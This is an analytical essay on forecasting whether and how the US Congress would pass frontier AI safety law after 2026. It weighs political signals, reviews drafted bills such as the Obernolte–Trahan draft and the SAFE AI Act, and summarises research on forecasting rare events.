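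Some findings count against Leicht. The share of people naming AI itself as a concern tripled in 2026, so the concern did not stay hidden under other headings. When Navigator asked people for their top two worries about AI, 44% chose safety and security, while 35% chose the economy and 35% chose society. The safety and security category combined scams and cyberattacks with threats to humanity, so the result doesn't show how many people feared a catastrophe. An October Reuters/Ipsos poll came closer to measuring that. It found that 62% of voters worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future, according to a Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

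Leicht is therefore probably right that AI has more political weight than its place in a ranking of issues suggests, but nobody has measured how much more. Adding the 44% who prioritised jobs to the 21% who prioritised AI would overstate it, because many people chose both and many who chose jobs weren't thinking about AI. A pollster could measure it better by asking people who chose jobs or living costs what they thought was causing the problem, without mentioning AI.

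The subject of public concern also affects what a window would produce. Worry about electricity bills suggests rules on data centres, and worry about jobs suggests retraining money or limits on layoffs. Neither gives much reason to expect required testing of the most capable models, unless someone adds that to the popular legislation.

### Money, companies and committee posts

OpenSecrets, a non-profit that compiles lobbying disclosures, counted 158 organisations lobbying the federal government on AI in 2022, about 450 in 2023 and 648 in 2024. The first rise came during the policy response to ChatGPT and the second before the 2025 attempt to stop state regulation. OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. But the count of organisations gives a hospital group asking about billing software the same weight as a laboratory opposing safety tests.

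Campaign money is also an unclear signal of which direction policy will take. Leading the Future, a political fund opposed to heavy AI regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group supporting candidates who want safeguards. The totals rose before the events of 2026, but they indicate how much each side thought was at stake and little about who would win. Leicht expected Democratic leaders to be wary of clashing with technology donors, and the election results to be too noisy to show what the spending had achieved.

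Companies' policy requests have been more informative. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models, five months before Biden's order. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI rules, and in May the House voted to ban such rules. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 about three weeks before California's governor signed it. In September 2026 the companies' calls for a slowdown came before the White House accord.

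In all three years, company positions changed before policy did, but they also produced false alarms. No licensing law followed Altman's testimony, and no federal statute followed the calls for a slowdown. A company can ask for regulation because it is good publicity, or because it expects rules anyway and wants to help write them. Support for a named bill with published text is better evidence than support for "regulation", because the company can't later claim to have meant something milder.

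Committee posts are a less frequent signal, but an early one. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, chaired the Senate Commerce Committee in 2023 and 2024, and in the summer of 2024 it approved several AI bills, including the one by Thune and Klobuchar. Cruz, a Republican, took over in January 2025 and by June was promoting the Senate's version of the ban on state AI laws. The November 2024 election had made a Republican chair certain about seven months before that. Republicans still held the chair in 2026, and no frontier AI statute emerged.

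A chair decides what a committee considers but has much less say over the floor. None of the AI bills that Cantwell's committee approved in 2024 became law that year. A forecaster should therefore record separately who controls the committee, the floor of each chamber and the president's signature. Only control of the committee and the floors will change in January 2027.

### State laws and cosponsors

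*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of AI laws states passed each year rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024. Stanford's *AI Index*, the source of the series, counted 49 in 2023, so the number more than doubled just before Congress took up the ban on state laws. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and supporters of a federal override used the resulting patchwork as their main argument.

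In 2025, state activity thus came before an attempt to change federal AI policy, but the attempt went in the opposite direction. The 131 state laws would have been a misleading sign that Congress would soon regulate AI. In 2026, state laws made up much of the policy change, so they coincided with it.

In a raw count, a law and its repeal also both register as progress. Gaikwad and colleagues note that Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, which a tally of new laws could record as further growth. They recommend recording whether each instrument is in effect, enacted but not yet applicable, advisory or only proposed, and whether it gives the people affected anything they can invoke. For frontier AI, a short list of state laws that bind developers would be more useful than a large total made up mostly of rules on deepfakes and government software.

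Cosponsors from both parties are a more direct measure of support in Congress, but a large number in one chamber can be a misleading sign that a bill will become law. By February 2024, more than 60 senators from both parties had sponsored the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill on social media, which was enough to overcome a filibuster. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 that July, as the number of sponsors had suggested, but House leaders never brought it to a vote, and the bill expired when that Congress ended.

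Frontier AI bills have not come close to broad cosponsorship. Hawley and Blumenthal published a bipartisan framework in September 2023 and introduced a bill on testing advanced models in September 2025. Obernolte and Trahan released their proposal in 2026. Each effort had one lead sponsor from each party, as many failed bills do, and none had become law by December 2026. A cosponsor list that grows beyond the usual allies would be notable, especially if it includes committee leaders or members of the president's party who have previously opposed regulation. Cosponsor lists are public, dated and free, so they are easy to track.

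### Asking experts which events would change their minds

The series above exist because they were easy to collect. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, tried starting instead from a long-range question, whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

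Each participant named nearer-term events that would greatly change their long-range forecast. They estimated how likely each event was, and what their forecast would be if it happened and if it didn't. The researchers call the result a tree because each event splits the future into two branches, which further events can split again. The interviews produced 75 questions.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues then asked eight superforecasters for conditional forecasts to measure how informative each question would be. For comparison, they used the most active AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The average question from the trees resolving in 2030 was nine times as informative as the comparison questions. A difference that large would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time if the two groups were alike.

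The information value of an event depends on how likely it is as well as how much it would change the forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a specialist sees a 10% chance of a frontier AI statute by January 2029 and a 20% chance that leaders will schedule a floor vote by the end of 2027. The specialist would raise the statute forecast to 30% if they scheduled the vote and lower it to 5% if they didn't. The expected squared change in the forecast is 0.2 × 0.20² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.010, which is also the expected improvement in the Brier score.

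Suppose an AI disaster has a 1% chance of happening by the same date and would raise the forecast from 10% to 60%. The expected squared change is about 0.0025, a quarter as much, because the disaster probably won't happen and its absence would barely change the forecast. If a new poll is 95% likely to show majority support for regulation, and that result would raise the forecast only from 10% to 10.1%, the expected squared change is about 0.00002.

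The study had only eight participants, and its measure of information came from their own conditional forecasts, so it reflects which events they believed would matter. Nobody can yet check whether those events help predict extinction. The popular platform questions were also a weak comparison, since most people who wrote or answered them weren't trying to learn about the year 2100. The method should be easier to test on AI law, because a tree about a statute in the 2027–2029 Congress would resolve within about two years.

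### Which signals deserve weight before a crisis

The ratios in this ranking are judgements, and they apply to a federal statute that binds frontier developers. Another reader of the same record could reasonably halve or double the amount by which a ratio exceeds 1. "Before" means the signal moved ahead of that year's main policy changes or attempts.

| Rank | Signal | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | Judged ratio |
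|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Floor leaders, committee chairs and the president all want a bill | Absent; no statute | Absent; no statute | Absent; no statute | 4 |
| 2 | Cosponsors well beyond the usual allies, in both parties | Absent | Absent | Absent | 2.5 |
| 3 | Large developers back a published bill | Before, but only in general terms | Before, in California | Before the accord, in general terms | 2 |
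| 4 | A rising share of people name AI as a priority | No matching series | Series starts in December | With, then after | 1.5 |
| 5 | More state laws on frontier developers | Almost none | With | With | 1.3 |
| 6 | More lobbying and campaign money | With | Before | Before | 1.2 |
| 7 | More incidents and more press coverage | With | Rising anyway | With | 1.1 |
| 8 | Majority support for regulation | With | Flat | Slight rise | About 1 |

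The signal in the top row is useful mainly when it is absent. If all of those people want a bill in 80% of the years before a statute and in 20% of other years, then opposition from one of them should cut a 10% forecast to about 3%. The signal was right about Congress in September 2026, when most of the others were rising. It also overlaps least with the other seven, because leaders' positions can stay fixed while every measure of public attention rises.

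Cosponsors rank above company positions because signing a bill publicly commits a legislator, and a growing list might be a sign of some of the hidden willingness that Granovetter's model describes. The priority series might rank higher if it rose during a calm month, but so far its steep rises have coincided with alarming news that a forecaster would already have known about.

State laws and money would rank higher if the outcome being forecast were a federal attempt to override state rules. They would then deserve at least as much weight as company positions, because both rose before the attempts of 2025. A single serious incident can matter far more than row seven suggests, but it is itself a shock, not a sign that a shock is coming. Majority support ranks last because polls found it in every year since 2023, whatever Congress did.

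## What drafted bills reveal about the rules a window would produce

The signals ranked so far mostly concern whether Congress will act. Predicting what it would pass is often easier, because legislators in a hurry use text that already exists. A law on frontier AI has to define which developers it covers, name an agency to enforce it, set penalties and deal with state laws. Staff and lawyers need months to settle these points, and many of the points involve a bargain with someone who could otherwise block the bill. Copying an old draft saves much of that time and keeps the bargains already made.

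AI bills already reuse text from one another. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) reports that the Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 copies some of its transparency rules almost word for word from California's SB 53. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft also includes text from an older bipartisan bill to write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal AI standards office, into law. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a version of that bill in 2024.

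### Two laws with earlier drafts and one without

Much of the Patriot Act predated the September 11 attacks. The Treasury's new power to cut off foreign banks that launder money came from a bill that the House Banking Committee had approved in 2000. The ban on American accounts for shell banks, which have no physical office anywhere, came from a bill that Senator Carl Levin had introduced the month before the attacks. The Clinton administration had already proposed in 2000 to let investigators collect internet addressing data much as they collected dialled phone numbers. The provisions Congress added after the attacks included expiry dates for several surveillance powers. Many members wanted the expiry dates because they had little time to study the text.

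The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 drew on proposals made years before the Exxon Valdez spill of March 1989. Congress had created a fund in 1986 to pay for oil spills but didn't pass the law needed to use it until the 1990 act. The act also required double hulls on new tankers. American officials had asked for double bottoms at an international conference in 1973, but the conference rejected the proposal. Other parts of the act could only have come after the spill. One clause bars from Prince William Sound any tanker that spilled more than a million gallons after 22 March 1989, which in practice meant the Exxon Valdez.

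Congress's first response to the collapse of Lehman Brothers is a counterexample. On 3 October 2008, 18 days after the bankruptcy, President Bush signed a law that let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion on troubled assets. It grew out of a three-page proposal that the Treasury had sent to Congress two weeks earlier. Treasury staff had sketched a rescue that April but kept it private, so a forecaster who read every pending bill would have found nothing like it. The law's text was also a poor guide to how the money would be used. Within two weeks of the signing, the Treasury announced that it would spend $250 billion on bank shares, although it had asked for the money to buy bad mortgage assets.

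Drafts are therefore a better guide to new rules on subjects with a record of failed bills than in an emergency that the executive has to handle with new tools. Many AI bills have now failed. But two well-known cases of borrowing from earlier drafts are too few to tell how common the practice is.

A forecaster also needs to know how likely a drafted provision is to become law, and tracing a law back to its drafts doesn't show this. Suppose pending drafts contain 50 distinct provisions, and Congress passes a law with ten provisions, eight of them from the drafts. Then 80% of the law came from drafts, but only 16% of the drafted provisions became law. The drafts narrow the possibilities, but the forecaster still has to predict which provisions will pass.

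*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills on frontier AI up to June 2026 and finds that the most demanding ones failed, while more modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. California followed this pattern when it vetoed SB 1047 and adopted SB 53 a year later. A duty that large developers already perform voluntarily is therefore more likely to become law than one that would change how they build models.

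### The American proposals in December 2026

No safety bill in the table has passed either chamber. All bills in this Congress expire when it ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce them again.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte–Trahan draft) | Require safety frameworks, incident reports and audits; override state laws on AI development for three years | Discussion draft published 4 June |
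| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, with Franklin and Trahan) | Set similar safety duties that vary with a developer's size, as a uniform national standard | Introduced 23 July; no floor vote |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Require frameworks and incident reports; allow emergency action against dangerous models; keep stronger state laws | Outline published 19 November; no bill text |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | Require a shutdown mechanism that the company controls | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September |
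| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Require developers to take part in federal testing before release | Introduced in September 2025; no floor vote |
| Commission or special committee on AI | Study risks and propose laws, with no duties on developers | Several versions proposed; none created |
| Chip controls | Restrict exports of AI hardware | Under negotiation for the defence bill |

The Obernolte–Trahan draft is the most detailed. Its main safety duties would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). These developers would have to publish how they judge whether a model poses a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. CAISI would license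 independent auditors and get $100 million a year.

Bullock, who works on AI law and favours a stronger version of the bill, finds two gaps. Auditors could judge a company's precautions inadequate, but the draft doesn't clearly require the company to fix them. The draft would also protect employees who report illegal conduct, but not those who report a grave danger that breaks no law. Trahan's office has signalled that it might change both provisions.

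The override of state laws is harder to assess. It would cover any state law "specifically regulating" AI development. Bullock says no existing federal override uses that phrase, so judges would have no precedent for interpreting it. Under a narrow reading, the override would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with a federal equivalent, but Bullock expects courts to read it more broadly. A document from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) already lists, among the laws the draft would override, a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks for AI-generated media.

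Even a correct forecast of the statute would leave much of its effect unknown, because the Commerce Department and CAISI would write the rules on what a safety framework must contain and who may audit one. Bullock notes that Elon Musk's company xAI meets SB 53's requirements with a cursory document, which federal rules could prevent, but also that the commerce secretary has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

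The SAFE AI Act has much the same core but takes the opposite approach to the states. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs, a California Democrat, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, likes that it leaves room for her state's own safeguards. The outline also proposes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The sponsors are still taking advice on the wording.

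John Kennedy's bill is much narrower. It would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch that the company would operate. Kennedy asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut any senator can block. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that the Republican Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build such a switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea as another delay.

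The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would go further than any of these by barring developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The Next Web's *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (2026) describes the bill as covering civil liberties and labour protections as well as national security. A bill from Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

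Plans from Democratic senators show what could be added next year. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles in October that include federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). In a letter, John Hickenlooper called for third-party evaluation and a select committee on AI, and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Chris Van Hollen wanted mandatory independent evaluation, liability for developers and a joint committee of both chambers (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026). His defeat in the leadership race makes the joint committee less likely, but it is weak evidence about the prospects for evaluation, which other proposals also include.

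The overlap between proposals is more informative than any one of them. All three House texts include published frameworks, incident reports and some kind of outside check. If Congress passes safety duties for frontier developers, a forecaster could reasonably put the chance that the law requires published frameworks and incident reports at 85%. The chance that it overrides state safety laws should be closer to 50%, because the House texts differ on this and each position has sponsors from both parties.

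### European and international texts

The European Union's AI Act is already law, and some of its rules can be changed without a new statute. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can change that threshold unless the Parliament or the member states object. Broader changes have to go through the full legislative process, and proposals can be withdrawn before they pass. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive on liability for harm from AI, but in 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal, which made the directive a less likely product of the next window.

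The Council of Europe's convention on AI, opened for signature in September 2024, sets general duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and largely leaves national security to governments. The Seoul commitments deal more directly with frontier safety but are voluntary. Neither gives governments a duty to tell one another about a dangerous AI incident. Before Chernobyl, governments already had voluntary guidelines on notification, which they turned into a treaty after the accident, so a similar agreement on AI would need more drafting after an incident.

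### How the type of shock steers the rule

The type of shock affects which drafts look relevant. Security alarms in 2026 led mainly to security measures. Bullock recounts that after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, with unprecedented hacking abilities, the White House ordered a voluntary testing programme under the National Security Agency. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from a related model, Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public. Those powers were not designed for AI models, but the department could use them immediately. Mythos also helped produce a draft, since Trahan named it as a reason for backing the bill with Obernolte.

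A larger cyberattack would therefore favour testing for hacking ability, duties to contain AI agents, and sharing of threat information. The June draft already includes an extension through 2035 of a law that lets companies share such information without breaking antitrust rules.

Harm to children would push legislators towards rules for chatbots, such as age checks. Leicht would prefer tests for deception and for flattery that keeps users attached, because the same faults could matter in more powerful systems. If large job losses opened the window, legislators would probably turn to retraining, unemployment support and better statistics. The June draft has a section on labour-market data, but its drafters did not include it to restrain frontier developers. Neither kind of harm would naturally lead legislators to require audits for catastrophic risk.

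A rival's advance could speed up AI development. After Sputnik, Congress funded education and research. In 1958 it created NASA, and the Defense Department set up the research agency now called DARPA. If a Chinese developer took a clear lead in AI, the nearest equivalents would be public money for computing, tighter chip controls and weaker limits on American companies. A Chinese lead would also help those who want to stop states from regulating AI. The White House already argues that development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with foreign policy implications, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, though it would let states keep their laws on fraud and child protection.

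The policy that follows a shock can also have little to do with it. In 1998 Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made it American policy to support removing Saddam Hussein from power. Some people who had argued for that held senior posts when al-Qaeda attacked in September 2001. Congress authorised war against Iraq in October 2002, and the 9/11 Commission later found no evidence that Iraq had cooperated with al-Qaeda in the attacks. The attacks had made Americans more willing to accept a war, and officials who already wanted Saddam removed used that willingness.

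This supports the idea that windows favour ready policies, but it weakens the assumption that the policy adopted will fit the problem that opened the window. For each draft, a forecaster should ask who would promote it after an event it doesn't fit. After a cyberattack, for example, supporters of preemption could get another chance by arguing that 50 sets of state rules weaken national security.

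### A bundle or a clean safety law

Leicht expects a law from the post-midterm window to be a negotiated bundle. It might combine broader preemption, national security provisions, narrow rules on current harms and a federal version of SB 53. Leicht reasons that members of Congress will feel they have to do something but won't agree on what, so leaders will add provisions until enough factions have a win. Leicht worries that negotiators could trade broad preemption for rules on incidental harms, and drop careful frontier provisions that got in the way of a deal. Leicht advises advocates to build those frontier provisions into popular measures on children or work instead of offering them separately.

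The June draft closely resembles Leicht's bundle. Its 269 pages and 45 sections also cover schools, labour data and research computing. Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would accept preemption. He won Trahan's support by accepting safety duties that were not in the 2025 proposal to ban state AI laws.

Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which counts against the forecast. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists only frontier subjects among its contents, including model documentation, audits and incident reports. Bundling more subjects into a bill can attract opponents as well as supporters. Roll Call reports that one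 group advertised against preemption in Trahan's home state before the June draft was out, and that another praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but opposed it over preemption.

Narrow bills also have an advantage when leaders want to act quickly. After a frightening incident, they may prefer a ten-page bill on containing AI agents to a broad agreement on schools, jobs and state powers. The 2022 gun law combined several subjects within a month, but its negotiators left out the most disputed ones.

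Leicht's forecast therefore seems more likely to hold if the new Congress takes up AI on its own schedule than if a sudden shock makes it act. A president who dislikes safety duties also makes a bundle more likely, since preemption of state AI laws is one of the few things Democrats could offer in exchange for a signature. Checking the forecast later requires agreeing now on what counts as a bundle. One workable definition is a single law that puts safety duties on frontier developers and either overrides state AI laws or also regulates AI's effects on children or work. A defence bill whose only AI provision was a clause on chips wouldn't count.

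### A small tree of outcomes

The tree below is conditional on a window for AI policy opening in the United States in 2027 or 2028. Its branches divide the possibilities by what opened the window, who acts within a year, and which instrument they use. If several bodies act, only the first in this order counts: Congress, the federal executive, the states. If Congress passes both kinds of statute, the one with frontier duties counts, and a binding order counts ahead of a voluntary accord. These rules place each history on only one branch, so the total can't exceed 100%.

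All the probabilities are illustrative. Suppose that a cyberattack or runaway AI agents open 40% of these windows, that Congress acts in half of those cases, and that 60% of the resulting laws include safety duties on frontier developers. Then 12% of windows (40% × 50% × 60%) produce a law with such duties, which is the first figure in the table.

| What opens the window | Statute with frontier duties | Other federal statute | Binding federal order or rule | Voluntary federal accord | State law only | Nothing new | Total |
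|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack or runaway agents | 12% | 8% | 8% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 40% |
| Harm to children or jobs | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 20% |
| A rival's advance | 1% | 7% | 8% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 20% |
| New Congress, no single shock | 8% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 4% | 4% | 20% |
| **All windows** | **23%** | **23%** | **19%** | **13%** | **13%** | **9%** | **100%** |

Congress acts in 46% of these windows, and half of the laws it passes bind frontier developers. "Other federal statute" includes chip controls, rules for chatbots and a bare override of state laws, so it covers laws that loosen regulation as well as laws that tighten it. If the chance of any window in those two years were 60%, the overall chance that a window would produce a federal statute binding frontier developers would be about 14%.

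The tree is easy to revise because a new draft usually affects only some of its branches. If the SAFE AI sponsors publish a full bill in February and the new committee chairs back it, the forecaster might raise the 60% in the cyberattack branch to 70%. The first figure would then become 14%, the figure beside it would fall from 8% to 6%, and the total for frontier statutes would rise from 23% to 25%. The 40% for cyberattacks shouldn't change, because publishing a bill doesn't make an attack more likely. If the bill also seems likely to make Congress act instead of leaving the matter to the president, the 50% should rise too, and the executive's share should fall by the same amount.

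A tenth bill that copies SB 53 should barely change a forecast of the rules a window would produce. A detailed proposal for licensing AI models should change it more, because it would give Congress a ready draft where it previously had none.

Every bill will lapse on 3 January, so a lapse alone is no reason to change the forecast. If Obernolte and Trahan reintroduced the FRONTIER Act with more cosponsors, the lapse would have done the bill little harm. If they split over preemption and neither reintroduced it, the forecaster might cut the 60% to 45%, which lowers the first figure to 9% and the total for frontier statutes to 20%. Some of its text could still appear in a rival bill, so the forecaster should search new drafts for the old provisions before removing them from the tree.

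## How well forecasters handle long calm and sudden change

Forecasters must estimate the probabilities on an outcome tree and then revise them, possibly through years in which little happens. Researchers have studied both tasks, using very long-range political forecasts and laboratory games in which conditions change without warning. Meteorologists and statisticians have also found that the obvious ways of grading forecasters give misleading results when the event is rare.

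### Forecasts for 25 years ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political forecasts from experts in the late twentieth century, mostly for one to five years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues recall that the experts had trouble beating simple extrapolation from base rates when they forecast economic indicators and changes of leader or policy. Policy changes are the closest thing in that record to an AI statute, so someone forecasting a statute needs a good reason to move far from the base rate.

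As a sideline, Tetlock asked some questions that nobody could fully score until 2022. In 1988, 13 people, including four nuclear weapons specialists, estimated the chance that each of 21 countries and groups would declare itself a nuclear power, and back the claim with a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, a second group of 34, including 11 nuclear specialists, answered similar questions. They also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions, a subject in which nine of them specialized. The table gives Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts, where lower is better.

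| Subject | How often it happened | Always forecasting that frequency | Always forecasting no change | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 12% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders and secession | 23% | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Always forecasting the true frequency is a demanding standard, because nobody in 1988 or 1997 knew what the frequency would be. Specialists and generalists both beat it on nuclear and border questions. The nuclear specialists beat it by a wide margin, but the border specialists did no better than the generalists.

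Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues graded the same forecasts by AUC in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*. AUC is the chance that a real case gets a higher probability than a non-case. On the 25-year nuclear questions, specialists scored 0.97, almost the same as their 0.98 at five years, while generalists scored 0.89. On border questions, scores fell from 0.86 at five years to 0.75 at 25, and expertise didn't slow the decline.

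The nuclear specialists were better than generalists at distinguishing countries that would acquire nuclear weapons from those that wouldn't. On average, they put the chance at 71% to 75% for Pakistan, India and North Korea, which all went on to test weapons, while generalists put it at 51% to 54%. The specialists also gave lower chances than generalists did to Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, which didn't test weapons. When specialists put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists.

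The commentator Treisman suggested that expertise helps most when causes are regular enough to learn but not so regular that everyone can see them. For example, a state needs money, technology and a motive to build a nuclear weapon, whereas borders change for many local reasons. A federal statute on frontier AI partly resembles both cases, because its route through Congress is well known but almost any event could get a bill moving.

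The evidence for this long-range skill is thinner than the number of forecasts suggests, because only three countries became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues report that treating every five-year specialist forecast of 30% or more as a warning would have caught 82% of new nuclear powers, with a false-alarm rate of 4%. But the only new nuclear power within five years was Pakistan, in 1998, so the 82% means that nine of the 11 specialists had given Pakistan at least a 30% chance.

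Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought a risk was small had to round it to 0% or 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero. The measure of expertise was crude. The researchers had also chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and the period turned out to be calm.

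In the study, "slow-moving" meant that fewer than a quarter of cases changed over 25 years. A frontier AI statute with a 3% to 10% chance of passing each year would have a 53% to 93% chance of passing within 25 years, which is outside the range the study tested.

#### Risk over several periods

The study also checked whether each person's forecasts for different periods were consistent. If the risk stays constant, a 20% chance within five years implies 36% within ten and 67% within 25. Forecasters raised their estimates for longer periods, by an average of four percentage points between five and ten years and eight more between ten and 25. But most of those who gave a five-year estimate of 10% or higher didn't raise it enough for the longer periods. Nuclear specialists came closest to the figures that a constant risk implies.

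They may have stayed too close to their first number. Or they may have expected the risk to fall, in which case compounding a constant rate is the wrong standard. A forecaster can check which applies by calculating the chance their figures imply for each later year. Suppose someone gives a frontier AI statute a 10% chance in 2027 and a 15% chance by the end of 2031. That leaves a chance of only about 1.4% in each of the four years after 2027. The forecaster may have a reason to expect such a drop, but more likely hasn't noticed it.

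The group's average forecast was also more accurate than most members' forecasts at every range. Its advantage over a typical individual was largest at 25 years, where much of the disagreement seems to have been noise.

### Noticing that conditions have changed

A forecaster who thinks of Congress as either quiet or active has to judge from imperfect signals whether it has switched. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) turned this kind of problem into a game with a known right answer.

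Participants watched a computer draw ten balls, one at a time, starting with an urn that held more red balls than blue. Before each draw, the computer had a fixed chance of switching permanently to an urn with more blue balls than red. Participants knew this chance and the mix of balls in each urn. After each draw, they estimated the probability that the switch had happened.

The correct calculation has two steps. Let o be the odds that the switch has already happened, q the chance of a switch before each draw, and d the probability of drawing a blue ball from the blue urn divided by the probability of drawing one from the red urn. First, allowing for a switch just before the next draw changes the odds to (o + q)/(1 − q). Then a blue ball multiplies those odds by d, and a red ball divides them by d.

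The table applies this rule to two of Massey and Wu's settings, after a long run of red balls.

| | Stable setting, noisy signals | Unstable setting, clear signals |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a switch before each draw | 2% | 20% |
| Blue balls in the red urn and in the blue urn | 40% and 60% | 10% and 90% |
| Probability of a switch after a long run of red | 4% | 3% |
| After one blue ball | 9% | 72% |
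| After two blue balls | 15% | 97% |

After the long calm the two probabilities are almost equal, but the first blue ball should raise one by five percentage points and the other by almost 70. The length of the calm therefore gives forecasters little guidance on how much to revise their estimates when something finally happens. The right revision depends on how often conditions change and how reliable the signal is.

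Massey and Wu suspected that people would focus on the signals they see and give too little weight to how stable the setting is and how noisy the signals are, a tendency they call system neglect. People would then react too similarly in every setting. This predicts a relative pattern, in which people should lean most towards over-reaction in stable settings with noisy signals and most towards under-reaction in unstable settings with clear signals.

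In the first experiment, 40 people under-reacted to blue balls in 11 of the 12 settings. With the least stable urn and the clearest signals, a blue ball should typically have raised the estimate by 23 points, but it raised it by 12. With the most stable urn and the noisiest signals, it should have raised it by 5.6 points, but it raised it by 2.2. The shortfall in points was bigger with the least stable urn, as Massey and Wu predicted, but the shortfall as a share of the correct change was bigger with the most stable urn, so these averages alone only weakly support system neglect. A model fitted to all the answers gave stronger support, implying that people treated a 2% chance of a switch as about 3.4% and a 20% chance as about 10%.

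The second experiment tested whether people were just making random mistakes, which would pull estimates up when the right answer is near zero and down when it is near 100%. Massey and Wu chose sequences for which the right final answer was about the same in every setting. The 32 participants still tended to answer too high in the stable, noisy settings and too low in the unstable, clear ones.

In the third, 50 students guessed the colour of the next ball and earned nine cents for each correct guess. The best strategy was to start guessing blue once a switch was more likely than not. With the most stable urn and noisiest signals, students first guessed blue when the true probability of a switch was 11% on average. With the least stable urn and clearest signals, they waited until it was 90%.

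#### A replication and a challenge

In *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, Wang, Wu and Wu (2026) repeated the game with 30 people in a brain scanner and found the same pattern. Participants treated a 1% chance of a switch as about 3.7% and a 10% chance as about 6.5%, so a tenfold difference shrank to less than twofold. George Wu worked on both studies, so this isn't a fully independent check.

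A reviewer, whose comments the journal published, accepted the pattern but disputed the explanation. The reviewer suggested that people might pull each stated probability towards the average of those they had seen during the experiment, shade their reported beliefs towards 50%, or be bad at using percentages they have been told rather than learned from experience. Wang and colleagues replied that the 2005 experiments had already addressed such concerns. This reply answers the point about shading well, because the students who guessed colours never reported a probability, but it is weaker on averaging, which could produce the same early and late guesses.

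The pattern is the same under all of these explanations, and it matters more than the cause to someone watching Congress. A bigger problem in applying the games to Congress is that every participant was told the true chance of a change in state, which nobody knows for Congress. The games also lasted only ten draws, so they can't show how boredom or repeated false alarms affect a forecaster over five years.

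### Weak and strong signals after years of calm

In a larger study, *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) isolated the effect of signal strength. They showed 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about which of two equally likely states was true. Most earlier experiments had used only fairly strong signals and found that people under-react. People in this study also under-reacted to strong signals, but they over-reacted to weak ones, treating the very weakest as about twice as strong as they were.

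People over-reacted to signals with a likelihood ratio below about 1.8 and under-reacted to stronger ones. Most of the AI signals ranked earlier, including incident counts, state laws and polls, fall below that ratio. Agreement among congressional leaders and the president is above it, as is a broad list of cosponsors. We should therefore expect people to over-react to the signals that fill the news and under-react to the most informative ones.

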